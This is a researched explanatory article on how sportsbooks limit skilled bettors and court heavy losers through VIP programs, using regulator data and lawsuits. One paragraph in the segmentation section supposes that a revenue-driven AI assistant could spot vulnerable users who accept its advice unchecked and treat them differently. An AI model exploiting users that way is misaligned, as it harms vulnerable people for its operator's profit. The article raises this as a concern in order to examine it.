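# Personalized AI services that treat skilled and vulnerable users differently

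## How a sportsbook earns money and what it knows about each customer

An online sportsbook takes bets on sporting events through a website or an app. It sets the odds and pays the winners out of its own money. The business grew quickly in the United States after 2018, when the Supreme Court ruled the federal ban on sports betting unconstitutional. Hegarty and Whelan (2023), in *Calculating The Bookmaker's Margin*, report that thirty states had legalized sports betting in some form by the end of 2022, and count $186 billion in legal bets.

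Sportsbooks cut the maximum bet of some customers who are likely to win, and give bonuses and a personal host to some who lose heavily. This is called segmentation, which means sorting users into groups, or scoring them one by one, and treating them differently as a result. Airlines and supermarkets do it too, and people mostly don't mind. It is more serious in betting because the company's income is its customers' losses. The same sorting could arise in any service whose operator knows its users well and earns more from some than from others, which may turn out to include AI assistants.

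### Odds and the margin

Decimal odds are the amount a winning one-dollar bet returns, including the stake. In a tennis match between two equally good players, fair odds on each would be 2.00, because a bettor would double the money half the time, lose it the other half, and break even in the long run. A sportsbook might offer 1.95 on both players instead.

Dividing 1 by the odds gives the implied probability, the chance of winning at which the bet would break even. At odds of 1.95, this is 1/1.95, or 51.3%, for each player. The two implied probabilities add up to about 102.6%, a sum bookmakers call the overround, while the real chances add up to 100%. A customer who stakes $100 on either player gets back $195 half the time and nothing otherwise, which averages $97.50. The bookmaker's margin is the customer's expected loss, 2.5% of the stake.

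The economist Karl Whelan's *How to Calculate the Bookmaker's Profit Margin* shows that the margin is 1 minus the reciprocal of the overround. Many betting guides instead subtract 100 from the overround, which would give 2.6% here. The error is small in this case, but at an overround of 150% the guides' method gives 50%, while the true margin is 33%.

Most bets cost more than this one. Hegarty and Whelan used the average closing odds on 84,230 European soccer matches to calculate what a bettor would have lost by backing every outcome. The overround formula predicted a loss of 6.5%, but the actual loss was 7.8%. For 58,112 tennis matches, the figures were 5.4% and about 7.5%. The formula underestimates losses because it assumes the same margin on every outcome, while bookmakers charge more on unlikely ones. The tenth of soccer bets least likely to win lost 17% on average, and the tenth most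 likely to win lost 2%.

*Market Structure and Prices in Online Betting Markets* (Whelan and Hegarty, 2026) attributes the gap to how much customers disagree. Suppose Manchester City has an 80% chance of beating Burnley. Fair odds on City are 1.25, but a customer who believes the chance is 90% will accept odds as low as 1.11. Burnley has a 20% chance, so its fair odds are 5.00, but a fan who believes the chance is 30% will accept odds as low as 3.33. At those lowest odds, the Burnley fan would lose a third of the stake on average, and the City backer a ninth. The price of a bet therefore depends on how wrong its buyers are, even before the company looks at individual customers.

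Parlays, which pay only if several predictions all come true, raise the cost further. Four independent bets at odds of 1.95 combine to pay about 14.5, where fair odds would be 16, which raises the sportsbook's margin from 2.5% to 9.6%. In the few US states that report parlays separately, they bring in 60–75% of sportsbook revenue from 25–35% of the money staked, according to press figures in Stanford's *The Rise of Sports Betting*.

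DraftKings (2025), one of the two largest American operators, told the Massachusetts regulator that it had kept 8.9% of all stakes in the state over the last three months of 2024. The monthly figure ranged from 6.6% to 11.7%, depending on who won the games.

Customers pay the margin more than once because they bet the same money again. If a customer bets a deposit three times over and loses an average of 8.9% each time, about 76 cents of each dollar remains. That is close to the Bank of America Institute's finding from 2026 payments data that customers took out less than 75 cents for each dollar they sent to betting platforms (Gioino, 2026, *One in five Americans call sports betting an investment*).

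### Why a few customers can expect to win

At odds of 1.95, a bettor needs to win 51.3% of the time to break even. Someone who can pick out bets with a real 54% chance of winning gets back an average of 0.54 × 1.95 = 1.053 dollars per dollar staked, a profit of 5.3 cents. Such bets exist because odds are estimates and because bookmakers sometimes offer generous odds on purpose. *Beating the bookies with their own numbers* (2017) gives two motives for doing so, to attract customers and to draw money to one side of a game when too much has been bet on the other. Its method, which requires no knowledge of soccer, combines many bookmakers' odds into a consensus probability and then looks for a bookmaker whose odds are higher than that probability justifies.

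Bettors can profit without being better forecasters than bookmakers. *Beating the House* (2019) finds that bookmakers predict results more skillfully than bettors across several American sports, but it also builds a betting strategy that made a consistent profit. This is possible because bettors can choose which wagers to take from all those the sportsbook must price. According to CBS Sports' *Massachusetts regulators probe sportsbooks limiting expert bettors*, a FanDuel executive told state regulators that the company might carry 2,700 events with up to 37,000 different wagers, and conceded that "some users may have more information than we do."

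The share of customers who come out ahead depends on what is counted. A study led from the University of California San Diego followed the digital payments of 717,724 American online gamblers over five years. About 96% appeared to lose money and 4% made money, according to Clark (2024), though the sample includes casino games, where sports knowledge doesn't help. The Gambling Commission, the British regulator, collected data on almost 15 million active betting accounts and found 25.42% in lifetime profit, according to *As the Commission focuses on account restrictions, caution is needed* (2025), a summary by the law firm Wiggin. The British figure counts accounts rather than people, so someone with several accounts can be in profit on one and still lose money overall.

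Luck also puts many accounts in profit. If customers bet on coin flips at odds of 1.95, about 38% will be ahead after ten flips and about 21% after a thousand, even though none of them has any skill at it. A sportsbook therefore learns rather little from past results about which customers will keep winning, so it has good reason to look at how they bet.

### The other side of the bet

A bookmaker can make a profit on average without balancing the money staked on each side. Suppose two tennis players are equally likely to win and the bookmaker offers odds of 1.95 on each. If customers stake $100 on each player, the company takes in $200, pays out $195 and keeps $5 whoever wins. If they instead stake $1,000 on the first player and $100 on the second, the company loses $850 if the first player wins and gains $905 if the second does. Its average profit is $27.50, the same 2.5% of stakes. Popular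 accounts describe bookmakers as middlemen who balance the stakes and keep the margin, but Whelan and Hegarty argue that they maximize profit and accept some risk.

Now suppose the $1,000 came from people who knew that the first player's real chance of winning was 54%. The company would then lose about $43 on average. Its results therefore depend heavily on who bet on the side with more money.

The company's accounts show the same exposure on a large scale. In its shareholder letter for 2023, DraftKings reported strong growth despite a run of results that favored customers, which it described as "the worst stretch of sport outcomes" it had seen as a public company.

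Unlike a sportsbook, a betting exchange matches customers who want opposite sides of a bet and charges a fee, and the loser's money goes to the winner. Prediction markets, where people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens, also let customers trade with one another. Gioino reports that these markets grew from 9% of legal US sports-betting volume at the start of 2026 to 27% during the World Cup. Their users can lose just as badly. Buyers of low-priced contracts on Kalshi, one of these markets, take big losses, according to a summary in Whelan, in *Research on Economics of Sports Betting*. But an exchange that only collects fees has no reason to mind if a customer wins, and it earns more from customers who trade constantly.

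The executive chairman of PrimeSports, a small operator, told the Massachusetts hearing that the company welcomes expert bettors because an early bet from a well-informed customer shows where its odds are wrong. The large companies at the same hearing described such customers mainly as a cost.

### What an account records

An online betting account can't be anonymous, as a cash bet at a counter can, partly because the law requires checks on age, identity and location. The American operator Fanatics says in its *Privacy Notice* (2024) that it collects the time, amount, event and result of each bet, as well as payment details, precise location, browsing activity and customer-service chats. It says it also buys data from brokers and draws inferences to build a profile of each customer. Hard Rock Digital's *Privacy Policy* also lists banking history, credit reports and income verification, which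 the company says it uses for purposes that include preventing money laundering and promoting responsible gambling.

Sportsbooks also record the odds at which each customer bet, and these records are among the most useful for spotting skill. In December 2024 the Massachusetts Gaming Commission asked its licensed operators for reports comparing the odds that individual customers had taken with the final odds before the event, and every operator responded (*Notice of Meeting and Agenda*, 2025).

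A customer who wants to cut down or stop can set a limit on deposits or self-exclude, which means asking the company to bar them from betting. DraftKings (2025), in a presentation published by the Alaska legislature, lists both tools along with real-time alerts about abnormal behavior. These exist to protect people, but they also give the company a dated record of who has tried to cut down.

The most detailed account of such a system comes from a British lawsuit that a gambling addict brought against Sky Betting and Gaming over its conduct between 2017 and 2019. Computer Weekly's *High Court* reports evidence from the case that the company held about 500 behavioral data points on each customer and updated them continuously. They included the customer's favorite time of day to gamble and whether the customer was "high value," according to the trade press article *High Court rules against 'parasitic'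 online ad profiling* in Decision Marketing. The marketing team used the data to build models that predicted what each customer would do next, such as whether someone who bet before matches would also bet during them.

The High Court ruled against the company, but in April 2026 the Court of Appeal set aside the judgment on liability and sent the case back (*RTM v Bonne Terre Ltd*, 2026). The appeal judges held that the trial judge had used the wrong legal test for consent, had no basis for finding that the company used cookies to send the man personalized marketing, and was wrong to treat its profiling as necessarily unlawful. The case still shows what the company recorded, but the courts have not decided whether its use of those records was lawful.

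*Digital Profiling in the Online Gambling Industry* (Christl, 2022), an earlier investigation of the same company, is consistent with this. The campaign group Clean Up Gambling funded the investigation, which used data that customers had obtained about themselves. One customer's file held 186 attributes, including a "win-back" value of £1,190, an estimate of what the person would lose after returning to the site. In September 2024, the UK data protection regulator reprimanded the company for using advertising cookies without consent in early 2023, but found no evidence that it had deliberately targeted vulnerable gamblers.

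### From records to decisions

Records of this kind show what customers did, but not what a bonus caused them to do, since many who bet after receiving one would have bet anyway. To measure the bonus's effect, a company can run a randomized experiment, offering the bonus to a random group of customers and comparing their behavior with that of the customers who don't get it. Because chance alone decides who gets the offer, with enough customers any sizable difference between the groups must come from the offer.

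The travel site Booking.com has published two such trials. In the first, described in *Free Lunch! Retrospective Uplift Modeling for Dynamic Promotions Recommendation within ROI Constraints* (2020), the company offered one group of customers a free benefit for booking a room and made no offer to another group. The promotion increased bookings but lost money. As a hypothetical example, if 120 of 1,000 customers book with the offer and 100 of 1,000 book without it, the offer has produced 20 extra bookings, but the company has paid for 120 benefits.

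Albert and Goldenberg (2021), in *E-Commerce Promotions Personalization via Online Multiple-Choice Knapsack with Uplift Modeling*, report a second trial with three levels of discount and a control group that got none. Every level raised purchases but cost more than it brought in. They then used the trial data to estimate how each kind of customer would respond to each discount, and assigned discounts so that the whole campaign would pay for itself. An experiment, a revenue target and enough data on each customer produced the segmentation, without anyone at the company having to hold a view about any group of travelers.

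A sportsbook could follow the same steps, but its extra revenue from a bettor is, on average, money the bettor has lost, whereas a hotel's extra revenue comes from a booked room. It is less certain whether sportsbooks randomize their offers in this way. Fanatics states that it evaluates the effectiveness of its marketing, and the Sky Betting judgment described a continuous feedback loop from customers' responses. Both descriptions are consistent with randomized trials but don't prove that the companies run them.

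### Skilled users and vulnerable users

A skilled user is one whose knowledge or care makes them unprofitable to the company. In betting, this is someone who regularly finds odds that are too generous. A vulnerable user is one who, briefly or for a long time, is more easily led into choices that harm them. Most customers are neither, but someone can be both, such as a skilled basketball bettor who cannot stop playing online slots. Losing a lot of money does not by itself make a person vulnerable, because a rich fan may lose thousands a month without hardship while a much smaller loss ruins someone else.

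A sportsbook cannot tell those two people apart by revenue figures alone. According to Computer Weekly, Sky Betting's own witnesses accepted at trial that some of its most attractive high-value customers might also be among those most at risk of harm. BNN Bloomberg's *Sports Betting Apps Are Even More Toxic Than You Thought* (2024) argues that, given the incentives, companies will keep exploiting vulnerable bettors until regulators step in. That is a commentator's prediction. The incentives make exploitation likely, but establishing that it occurred requires records of how companies treated their customers.

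A company that profits when some users do badly has a reason to find out which users those are. A company that runs an AI assistant for revenue, whether from subscriptions, advertising or sales commissions, may have a similar reason. It could earn less from a person who checks the assistant's recommendations against other sources than from one who accepts them late at night without checking, and the assistant might be able to tell the two apart from the conversation alone. The parallel is imperfect, because an assistant can make money by being useful, while a sportsbook's margin always comes out of its customers' stakes. How far it holds depends on what the assistant's owner, or its training, rewards.

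## Limiting customers who are likely to win

A sportsbook that suspects a customer of being skilled can leave the account open but accept only a few dollars on each bet. Sportsbooks do not publish how they choose whom to limit, and their answers to the Massachusetts regulator about this are confidential. Outsiders know about the process mainly from that regulator's definitions and results, from British statistics, and from the explanations that sportsbooks have had to send to customers they limit in Massachusetts since June 2026.

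### How a sportsbook recognizes skill

Suppose a customer bets on a tennis player on Monday at odds of 2.10. News and other bets then move the odds, and when the match starts on Wednesday, the final odds are 2.00 after removing the bookmaker's margin. These fair closing odds mean a 50% chance of winning, so each dollar staked at 2.10 returns 0.50 × 2.10 = 1.05 dollars on average, an expected profit of 5% of the stake.

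Closing line value measures how much better a customer's odds were than the final odds before the event began. Here it is also 5%, because 2.10 is 5% more than 2.00. The closing odds are a good benchmark because they are the sportsbook's last estimate and reflect injuries, team news and the bets of other well-informed customers.

A customer can regularly beat the closing line by a little and still lose money, because the odds a sportsbook posts at the close include its margin. If it closed at 1.95 on both players, the bet at 2.10 beat the posted odds by 7.7%. A bet at 1.98 beat them by 1.5% but would lose 1% of the stake on average, since the fair odds were 2.00.

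One good price could be luck, so the company needs to see a pattern. Closing line value shows one much sooner than wins and losses do. At odds of 2.10, a one-dollar bet either gains $1.10 or loses $1, and those swings are about 21 times as large as the skilled customer's expected profit of 5 cents. After 100 such bets, the skilled customer has a 69% chance of being ahead, while someone with no skill who bets on coin flips at odds of 1.95 has a 38% chance. The skilled customer needs about 1,760 bets before the expected total profit is twice the standard deviation of the results, a common threshold for ruling out luck.

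Closing line value does not depend on who wins the match. The bet at 2.10 scores 5% either way, and scores differ between bets only because the odds move by different amounts. With an assumed standard deviation of 10 percentage points, the customer would reach the same threshold after 16 bets. At ten bets a week, that takes less than two weeks, compared with more than three years using wins and losses.

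People can beat the closing odds without being good forecasters. Some use arbitrage, which means betting on both sides at different companies when their odds disagree. If one company offers 2.10 on the first player and another offers 2.00 on the second, a customer who splits $100 between them in the right proportion gets back about $102.44 whoever wins. Others exploit latency, the delay between something happening in a match and the sportsbook updating its live odds. Neither method requires an opinion about tennis, but the company that offered the generous odds loses as much on average as it would to an expert.

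This also means that a sportsbook may limit a customer who has lost money. In *Massachusetts May Tell Bettors Why They're Limited, And I Don't Care*, betting columnist Edelstein (2025) admits to practicing arbitrage and reports being limited even by sportsbooks where Edelstein was down thousands of dollars. Edelstein also suspects companies of posting bad odds on purpose to see who takes them, but concedes having no proof.

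### The stake factor

A company restricts a customer by lowering the account's stake factor, which sets the customer's maximum bet as a percentage of the default. If the default maximum on a match is $1,000, a stake factor of 1% cuts it to $10. The customer in the example could still bet at 2.10, but the expected profit on the largest allowed bet would fall from $50 to 50 cents.

Companies can also raise the stake factor. At 200%, the same customer could stake $2,000. Someone with no skill who bets the maximum at odds of 1.95 would then lose an average of $50 per bet instead of $25.

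In April 2025 the Massachusetts Gaming Commission asked operators whether they use artificial intelligence to set stake factors, whether a customer can get a lowered factor raised again, and whether one person can have different stake factors for different kinds of bet. It also asked how customers learn of a change. The operators answered these questions confidentially.

### The Massachusetts study

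The commission had begun looking into limits in spring 2024. It held a public roundtable that May, but every operator except Bally Bet withdrew about three days beforehand. According to the law firm Ifrah Law, they objected to discussing confidential practices in public and to the presence of known professional bettors.

In December 2024, the commission asked each operator how many customers it had registered in the state and how many had the default stake factor. For every customer above or below the default, it also asked for the stake factor, a report on closing line value, and whether the customer had a VIP host (an employee assigned to keep a high-spending customer betting). In June 2025, it asked for the same details on the same accounts to see whether stake factors had followed changes in closing line value. Operators took part voluntarily, on a promise of confidentiality, and the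 commission hired a data analyst to study the results.

The Massachusetts Gaming Commission reported in a staff memo on September 30, 2025 that customers who consistently beat the closing line were more likely to have their limits lowered, while those who did not were more likely to have them raised. Customers with raised limits were also far more likely to be VIPs, and very few limited customers were.

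On average across operators, 0.64% of Massachusetts accounts had a lowered betting limit in December 2024. Of the limited accounts, 12.7% could bet less than 1% of the default limit, 57.6% between 1% and 24%, 11.9% between 25% and 49%, 14.3% between 50% and 74%, and 3.4% more than that. On a market with a $1,000 default limit, about seven in ten limited accounts could bet less than $250.

Data from the second request showed that most customers' stake factors did not change over the six months, even when their closing line value had changed substantially. More of them should have changed if companies were continually adjusting limits to match skill. Companies may classify a customer once and rarely review the decision, or they may have too little new evidence, since someone with a $10 maximum has little reason to keep betting. The memo does not say which, but one of its proposals was to make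 operators review every lowered stake factor by hand every six months.

The study establishes a correlation, but the published version doesn't report its strength or break the results down by operator. According to the memo, the analysis covered only closing line value, and other variables probably affect stake factors too. The analysis also counts accounts, so one person limited by three companies appears three times.

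The commission asked for closing line values only for customers whose stake factor differed from the default, and for only a count of everyone else. Its data therefore can't show how many customers beat the closing line and kept their normal limit. Limited accounts may be a tiny share of all accounts but still include most of the skilled ones.

### The British figures

*Commercial restrictions by betting operators in the UK*, by the British regulator's chief executive (Rhodes, 2025), reports that companies had restricted 4.31% of the almost 15 million active accounts in the regulator's data (643,779 accounts) for commercial reasons. That total includes closed accounts and other measures. The closest match to the Massachusetts figure is the 2.68% of accounts with a lowered stake factor.

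| | Massachusetts | Great Britain |
|---|---|---|
| Accounts with a lowered stake factor | 0.64% | 2.68% |
| Of those, held to less than about 1% of the default | 12.7% | 22.4% |
| Of those, held to less than half of the default | 82.2% | 88.1% |

The published British bands add up to slightly more than 100%, so the last two figures in that column are approximate. British companies appear to limit about four times as large a share of accounts as companies in Massachusetts do, but part of the gap may come from how customers were counted. The Massachusetts request covered registered customers, who could include people who had stopped betting, while the British data covers only active accounts. Rhodes also notes that the rate varies significantly between companies, depending on factors such as their size and appetite for risk.

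British companies often do more than lower a customer's limit. They closed 2.23% of active accounts for commercial reasons, more than half of all restricted accounts. Because many accounts were recorded as both closed and having a lowered stake factor, Rhodes concludes that companies often lower a customer's stake factor before closing the account. Companies also stopped 0.83% of accounts from betting without formally closing them, in some cases by setting the stake factor to zero. They banned 0.25% from particular kinds of bet, such as bets on horse racing.

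The British data also shows that 46.78% of restricted accounts were in lifetime profit, compared with 25.42% of all active accounts. If those shares hold across the whole sample, companies restricted about 8% of the accounts in profit and 3% of those in loss. The other 92% of accounts in profit had no restriction, as one would expect if most of those customers were merely lucky and the companies could tell. Just over half of the restricted accounts had lost money overall, which fits the practice of judging customers by how they bet.

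Bettors report much higher rates. Racing Post's *Staking restrictions and account closures* reports that 31.8% of respondents to a survey of the newspaper's readers said a bookmaker had restricted at least one of their accounts in the past year. Readers of a racing paper who answer a betting survey are probably keener and better informed than the average customer, and they may hold several accounts. If each account had an independent 4.31% chance of restriction, someone with five accounts would have about a 20% chance of at least one restriction. But restrictions probably cluster on the same people, so nobody can convert the regulator's count of accounts into a count of people.

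### The case for limits and the bettors' replies

Operators say they have to manage their risk. The results of PrimeSports, the small operator that welcomes experts, give an idea of what it costs to accept everyone. Edelstein reports that in New Jersey it kept 1.78% of stakes in 2023, lost 1.16% in 2024 and kept 1.16% in 2025 through November. DraftKings, by comparison, kept 8.9% in Massachusetts in the last quarter of 2024. But PrimeSports attracts the professionals that other companies limit. If every company accepted them, each would get a smaller share than PrimeSports does now, and the cost per company would probably be lower.

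Other customers might pay some of that cost. At the commission's September 2025 meeting, the consultant Dustin Gouker predicted that operators would offer fewer kinds of bet, worse odds and fewer promotions if they could not limit bettors (Dorson, 2025, *Some Massachusetts Bettors Are Being Limited*). Companies in Illinois had responded to a new tax on each bet with surcharges or minimum stakes, which Gouker cited as an inexact comparison. Gouker wanted the state to allow betting exchanges and prediction markets, which have less reason to keep skilled bettors out.

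Companies also told the commission that they had limited the vast majority of affected bettors for violations rather than for winning, according to *Take It To The Limit*, from the industry newsletter Straight to the Point. Some misconduct does call for limits, such as opening extra accounts to claim a new-customer bonus several times or splitting a large bet between accounts to get around a maximum. A low maximum also reduces how much someone can make from fixing a match, and Massachusetts Gaming Commission rules already require operators to have procedures for spotting suspicious attempts to bet above their maximums.

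Several limited bettors have publicly denied their sportsbooks' accusations, and the Massachusetts data gives them some support. Bonus abuse would not by itself explain why bettors with low stake factors tend to have good closing line values, because a bonus is worth the same however the odds move afterward. Arbitrage would explain it, but arbitrage bettors are only accepting odds that the company chose to offer.

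Operators also argue that limits affect few people. *The Better You Bet, The Sooner You're Gone* (Edelstein, 2025) reports that BetMGM put the figure at about 1% of its Massachusetts accounts, and that FanDuel said only 0.043% of wagers were at the maximum allowed. Wyoming's regulator found that fewer than 1% of customers there faced restrictions and concluded that the problem was not widespread. FanDuel's figure is the least informative because it counts bets rather than customers, and a customer whose maximum has dropped to $10 may stop betting and no longer be counted.

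The bettors are asking for clear rules rather than a right to bet any amount. In the same column, Edelstein accepts that sportsbooks are businesses that manage risk, and asks them to publish their limits and say in advance what will get a customer restricted. Jordan Maynard, who chairs the Massachusetts commission, was most concerned about customers who take no advantage of a sportsbook but are limited anyway, and about how they could get their normal limits back.

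Britain's Gambling Commission believes companies may restrict successful bettors because discrimination law does not protect them as a group. But Rhodes worries that restrictions may push customers to illegal operators or lead them to bet through multiple accounts, which weakens the checks meant to prevent crime and protect consumers. Multiple accounts are also a concern with less skilled bettors, because a sportsbook can't track the losses of someone who bets under several names.

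### The Massachusetts notice rule

The September 2025 memo suggested that the commissioners could cap the share of customers an operator may limit, or require that raised limits go no further above the default than lowered ones go below it. Under the second option, if the default were 100 and a company's lowest stake factor were 1, its highest could be 199. This would prevent companies from letting their best-paying customers bet many times the default. Both options were proposals for further research. The commission first went ahead with a milder option from the memo, a duty to tell customers about their limits.

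A rule change in the Massachusetts Gaming Commission's *Revised Notice of Public Hearing* (2026) requires every operator's internal controls to include procedures for giving a customer "timely notice" of a limit. The notice must include "a specific explanation for the attachment of the limit(s)" and name the markets affected. The commissioners approved the change unanimously on February 26, 2026, and it took effect on June 1.

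The text sets no deadline in hours. *If You Get Limited In Massachusetts, You'll Now Know Why* (Edelstein, 2026) reports that the commissioners settled that and other details at their February meeting. A sportsbook must send the notice within 48 hours, and must send a new one, with a new explanation, each time it lowers the limit further. It must also notify customers limited before June 2026 and those whose limits followed them from another state. Companies must keep the notices so that the commission's staff can audit them. One operator had suggested telling customers that a limit was "due to a business decision," which Commissioner Paul Brodeur called "kind of offensive."

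The first notices went out on June 1, and bettors posted some of them online. DraftKings told one customer that it had seen activity "targeting perceived market inefficiency," and told another that they appeared to be exploiting latency in live odds. Both letters contained the garbled phrase "indicative of indicative of." Edelstein (2026), in *Bettors In Massachusetts Start Getting Letters On Why They’re Limited*, took this as a sign that they came from a template. FanDuel cited "pricing inefficiencies and/or market timing," and BetMGM warned that betting on "low-volume or unusual markets" could lead to limits, according to Blockport's *Massachusetts requires sportsbooks to disclose betting limits*.

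In most of the Fanatics notices that Legal Sports Report saw for *MA Sports Betting Apps Notify Limited Bettors But Questions Remain*, the company said that the customer's behavior matched "a network of restricted users that signal potential arbitrage positions." This wording suggests that the company compares each account with accounts it has already restricted. If so, it could limit a customer for resembling other people, and the customer would have trouble proving a mistake without knowing who those people were or how they were similar.

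In these letters, companies state why they limited someone, which the Massachusetts study could not show. Targeting market inefficiency means looking for odds that are too generous, which is what skilled bettors do. Card Player (2026) quoted one recipient of a Fanatics notice, who read it as a strange way to say "you were profitable so we didn't want your action." But people who post such letters online may not be typical recipients, and some notices alleged coordinated betting instead.

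The letters name a type of behavior but generally not the bets that led to the decision. A customer accused of arbitrage can't tell which bets looked suspicious or what to do differently. Companies have a reason to be vague, since customers could learn from a full explanation how to avoid detection. The commission had said it would review the letters and might change the rule if they proved too general.

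Some sportsbooks may have closed accounts to avoid explaining themselves. Blockport reports that sportsbooks closed some accounts after the rule took effect, and Parameter reports that certain operators did so to get around the disclosure requirement. Both are minor websites that may have relied on the same original report, so the claim remains unconfirmed. It is plausible because British betting companies commonly close accounts for commercial reasons. The Massachusetts rule covers customers whose betting a company "has limited," and an operator might argue that this doesn't include customers whose accounts it has closed.

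Under a notice rule, a sportsbook can still refuse a bet. Australia has gone further with a minimum-bet rule, which, according to Racing Post, ensures that a customer can place a bet to win a specified amount. If that amount were $1,000, for example, a customer could stake $909 at odds of 2.10, however low their stake factor. Britain has no such rule. Gouker's warning about worse odds and fewer kinds of bet would apply more strongly to a minimum-bet rule than to a notice rule, because the company would have to accept bets it expects to lose.

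## Keeping customers who lose heavily

Sportsbooks invite some of their highest-spending customers into VIP programs, which offer bonuses, gifts and often a VIP host. The Massachusetts study linked VIP status to raised betting limits. The CBS News article *Online betting companies lavish losers with rewards while capping winners*, published on October 26, 2026, describes "extravagant perks" for customers who are losing large sums.

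Companies do not regularly disclose how many customers are in these programs, according to Bandit Media's newsletter *Weeding Out Winners*. Most of what outsiders know comes from lawsuits, customers' emails and a few internal documents that reporters have seen.

### How a VIP program works

In a Wall Street Journal investigation, *A Psychiatrist Tried to Quit Gambling. Betting Apps Kept Her Hooked*, Sayre (2024) reports that betting companies assign hosts according to how much customers bet. Internal documents from PointsBet, an operator that Fanatics bought in 2023, describe one type of valued customer as a "Dave." A Dave was a man aged 30 to 45 who earned at least $150,000 a year, bet on about 100 days a year and staked $500 on average. A "Chad," whose average bet was under $20, was less desirable. A Fanatics spokesman said PointsBet had stopped using these terms by the time of the sale.

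A customer like Dave who bet once on each of those days would stake $50,000 a year. If the company kept 8.9% of that, as DraftKings did in Massachusetts in late 2024, he would lose about $4,450, which he could probably afford. But someone on a much lower income can bet just as much for a while by borrowing.

The ProPublica reporter Jake Pearson tested how DraftKings would treat a customer who showed signs of addiction by imitating a problem gambler for ten weeks in 2026, losing $10,000 (Pearson and Alcantara, 2026, *I Deliberately Bet Like a Problem Gambler. DraftKings Made Me a VIP*). About a week in, Pearson lost $1,800 on basketball in one night by chasing losses, which means making bigger bets to win back lost money. The next day, DraftKings invited Pearson to audition for its VIP program. This was a single account, and DraftKings may have responded to the amount staked rather than the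 loss. Chasing losses raises both, so a company that selects customers on stakes alone will still pick up people who are chasing.

VIP offers often require further betting. In January 2023, a DraftKings host offered one customer $30 in casino credits for every $1,000 she bet on slots over 72 hours, up to $1,000 in credits. To earn the full amount, she would have had to bet about $33,300. Assuming the slots kept 5% of the money bet, she would have lost about $1,670 on average to earn credits worth at most $1,000.

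Other perks are harder to price. Danny Funt, who wrote *Everybody Loses*, a book about sports betting, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that VIPs had thrown the first pitch at a baseball game and played pickup basketball on an NBA court. According to Funt, hosts offer these perks so that customers will see them as friends. A customer who cuts back then risks losing a friend as well as the perks.

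*Sports Betting Sites Make It All Too Easy to Lose Everything You've Got* (2026), an article republished by the office of Representative Andrea Salinas, describes a Connecticut schoolteacher who lost more than $100,000 in a year and a half. His DraftKings host texted him almost every day with bonuses and free tickets. He said the company never asked what he did for a living or whether he could afford his bets. DraftKings declined to comment.

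According to Sayre, hosts can also see when a customer last used the app and can offer credits to bring that person back. These records don't show whether a customer who has paused betting is on vacation or trying to quit.

The Massachusetts Gaming Commission also asked operators 17 questions about their VIP programs in its April 2025 request. It asked whether they check that a customer can afford to be a VIP, whether they use artificial intelligence to choose VIPs, and whether they cap the value of incentives. It also asked how often hosts may contact a customer, what they do when a customer stops replying, and whether hosts earn commission. These answers are confidential too, and the commission postponed its discussion of VIP programs to a later meeting. The public therefore knows what some hosts offered and how often they wrote, but not the companies' rules on these matters or how they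 pay their hosts.

### How much revenue comes from a few customers

The median online gambler in a study of more than 700,000 people deposited $136 over five years, or about $27 a year, according to BNN Bloomberg.

In 2019, 5% of players on New Jersey's regulated gambling sites made 75% of the bets and wagered 65% of the money, according to a Rutgers University study cited in Vixio's *Does US Dependence On VIP Gamblers Court Regulatory Danger?* On average, these players each wagered about 35 times as much as the others. These figures measure stakes, and a company's revenue from a customer also depends on which bets or games the customer chooses.

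According to the PointsBet documents, VIP sports bettors made up 0.5% of the company's customers in 2019 and 2020 and generated more than 70% of its revenue. In a company with the same proportions, 100,000 customers and $10 million in revenue, the 500 VIPs would bring in $14,000 each on average and everyone else about $30, so replacing one lost VIP would take more than 460 ordinary customers. PointsBet was a fairly small operator, and larger ones may depend less on VIPs. PGF Services' *Velvet Rope* (2026), a New Zealand guide to the industry's tactics, says that 86% of gambling profits "can come from just 5% of players," which describes a possible case rather than an average.

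Some of the biggest spenders can afford their losses, but a company loses a lot of revenue when any of them leaves. At an industry conference in May 2024, leading American operators said they were disciplined about cutting off VIPs whose gambling became a problem. Some acknowledged that this is harder when VIPs bring in a large part of their revenue, according to Vixio's *U.S. Operators Face VIP Responsible Gaming Challenges* (2024).

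### Kavita Fischer and DraftKings

Kavita Fischer, a psychiatrist who lives near Pittsburgh, downloaded the DraftKings app in November 2022 and began playing Slingo, a casino game similar to bingo. A VIP host introduced himself by email on December 9. Sayre's account of what followed draws on interviews, emails and financial records.

On January 9, 2023, Fischer told the host that she was "doing terribly" and should try a different game "or quit gambling completely." In the same email she asked for "some VIP love," and the host added $500 to her account. On March 8, she wrote that she was "hurting this week," asked for another bonus, and got another $500.

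Later that month she was $1,200 short on her mortgage and asked whether DraftKings offered loans to VIPs. The host said no, asked whether she was gambling within her means, and sent a link to tools for limiting her bets. When she replied that she was within her budget, he gave her $250 "to get you back in action."

In April, DraftKings told Fischer, without giving a reason, that she was no longer eligible for a host. She demanded that it close her account. In May, she told the company she was addicted and asked it to refund part of her losses. It refused and sent her gambling hotline numbers. According to Sayre's figures, she had lost about $141,000 to DraftKings in the first four months of 2023 and received more than $36,000 in credits, about a quarter of what she lost. She also gambled with other companies and lost more than $400,000 of her own money in a year.

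Fischer asked for several of these bonuses and told the host she could afford to play, which supports the view that DraftKings was serving a willing customer. But she had also talked about quitting and tried to borrow money for her mortgage. The only check on her finances in the emails was to ask Fischer herself, and an addicted gambler has an obvious reason to lie.

She sued DraftKings in federal court in New York in February 2025 for negligence and intentional infliction of emotional distress. The *Fischer vs. DraftKings Complaint* (2025) alleges that the company knew she was addicted to gambling. According to Front Office Sports' *Lawsuit Says DraftKings VIP Program 'Preyed On' Gambling Addicts*, the complaint counts 446 deposits between January 1 and April 2, 2023, almost five a day. They totaled more than $208,000, of which she allegedly lost over $153,000. That loss is larger than the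 one Sayre reports for a slightly longer period, perhaps because the two count credits differently. The complaint also alleges that DraftKings sent her six promotional emails in the week after the host asked about her budget, before she had answered him.

No court is known to have ruled on these allegations. Law360's page on *Fischer, MD v. DraftKings, Inc* (2025) lists a news report about the filing but none about a decision. The same federal court has rejected addiction claims in another suit against DraftKings, in which one plaintiff said that VIP hosts had encouraged him to keep gambling after he had bet many times his annual income (JD Supra's *Southern District of New York rejects addiction and consumer fraud claims*). That decision is a bad sign for Fischer, though it doesn't bind the judge in her case.

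### Christopher Sage and Terry Thompson

Two men from the Philadelphia suburbs, Christopher Sage and Terry Thompson, sued DraftKings and FanDuel in a Pennsylvania state court on March 24, 2026. They also sued the National Football League, the data company Genius Sports and five VIP hosts. One of their lawyers is Mark Gottlieb of the Public Health Advocacy Institute, a nonprofit at Northeastern University. He said in Northeastern Law's *Landmark Lawsuit* that he knew of no earlier online gambling suit against a VIP host.

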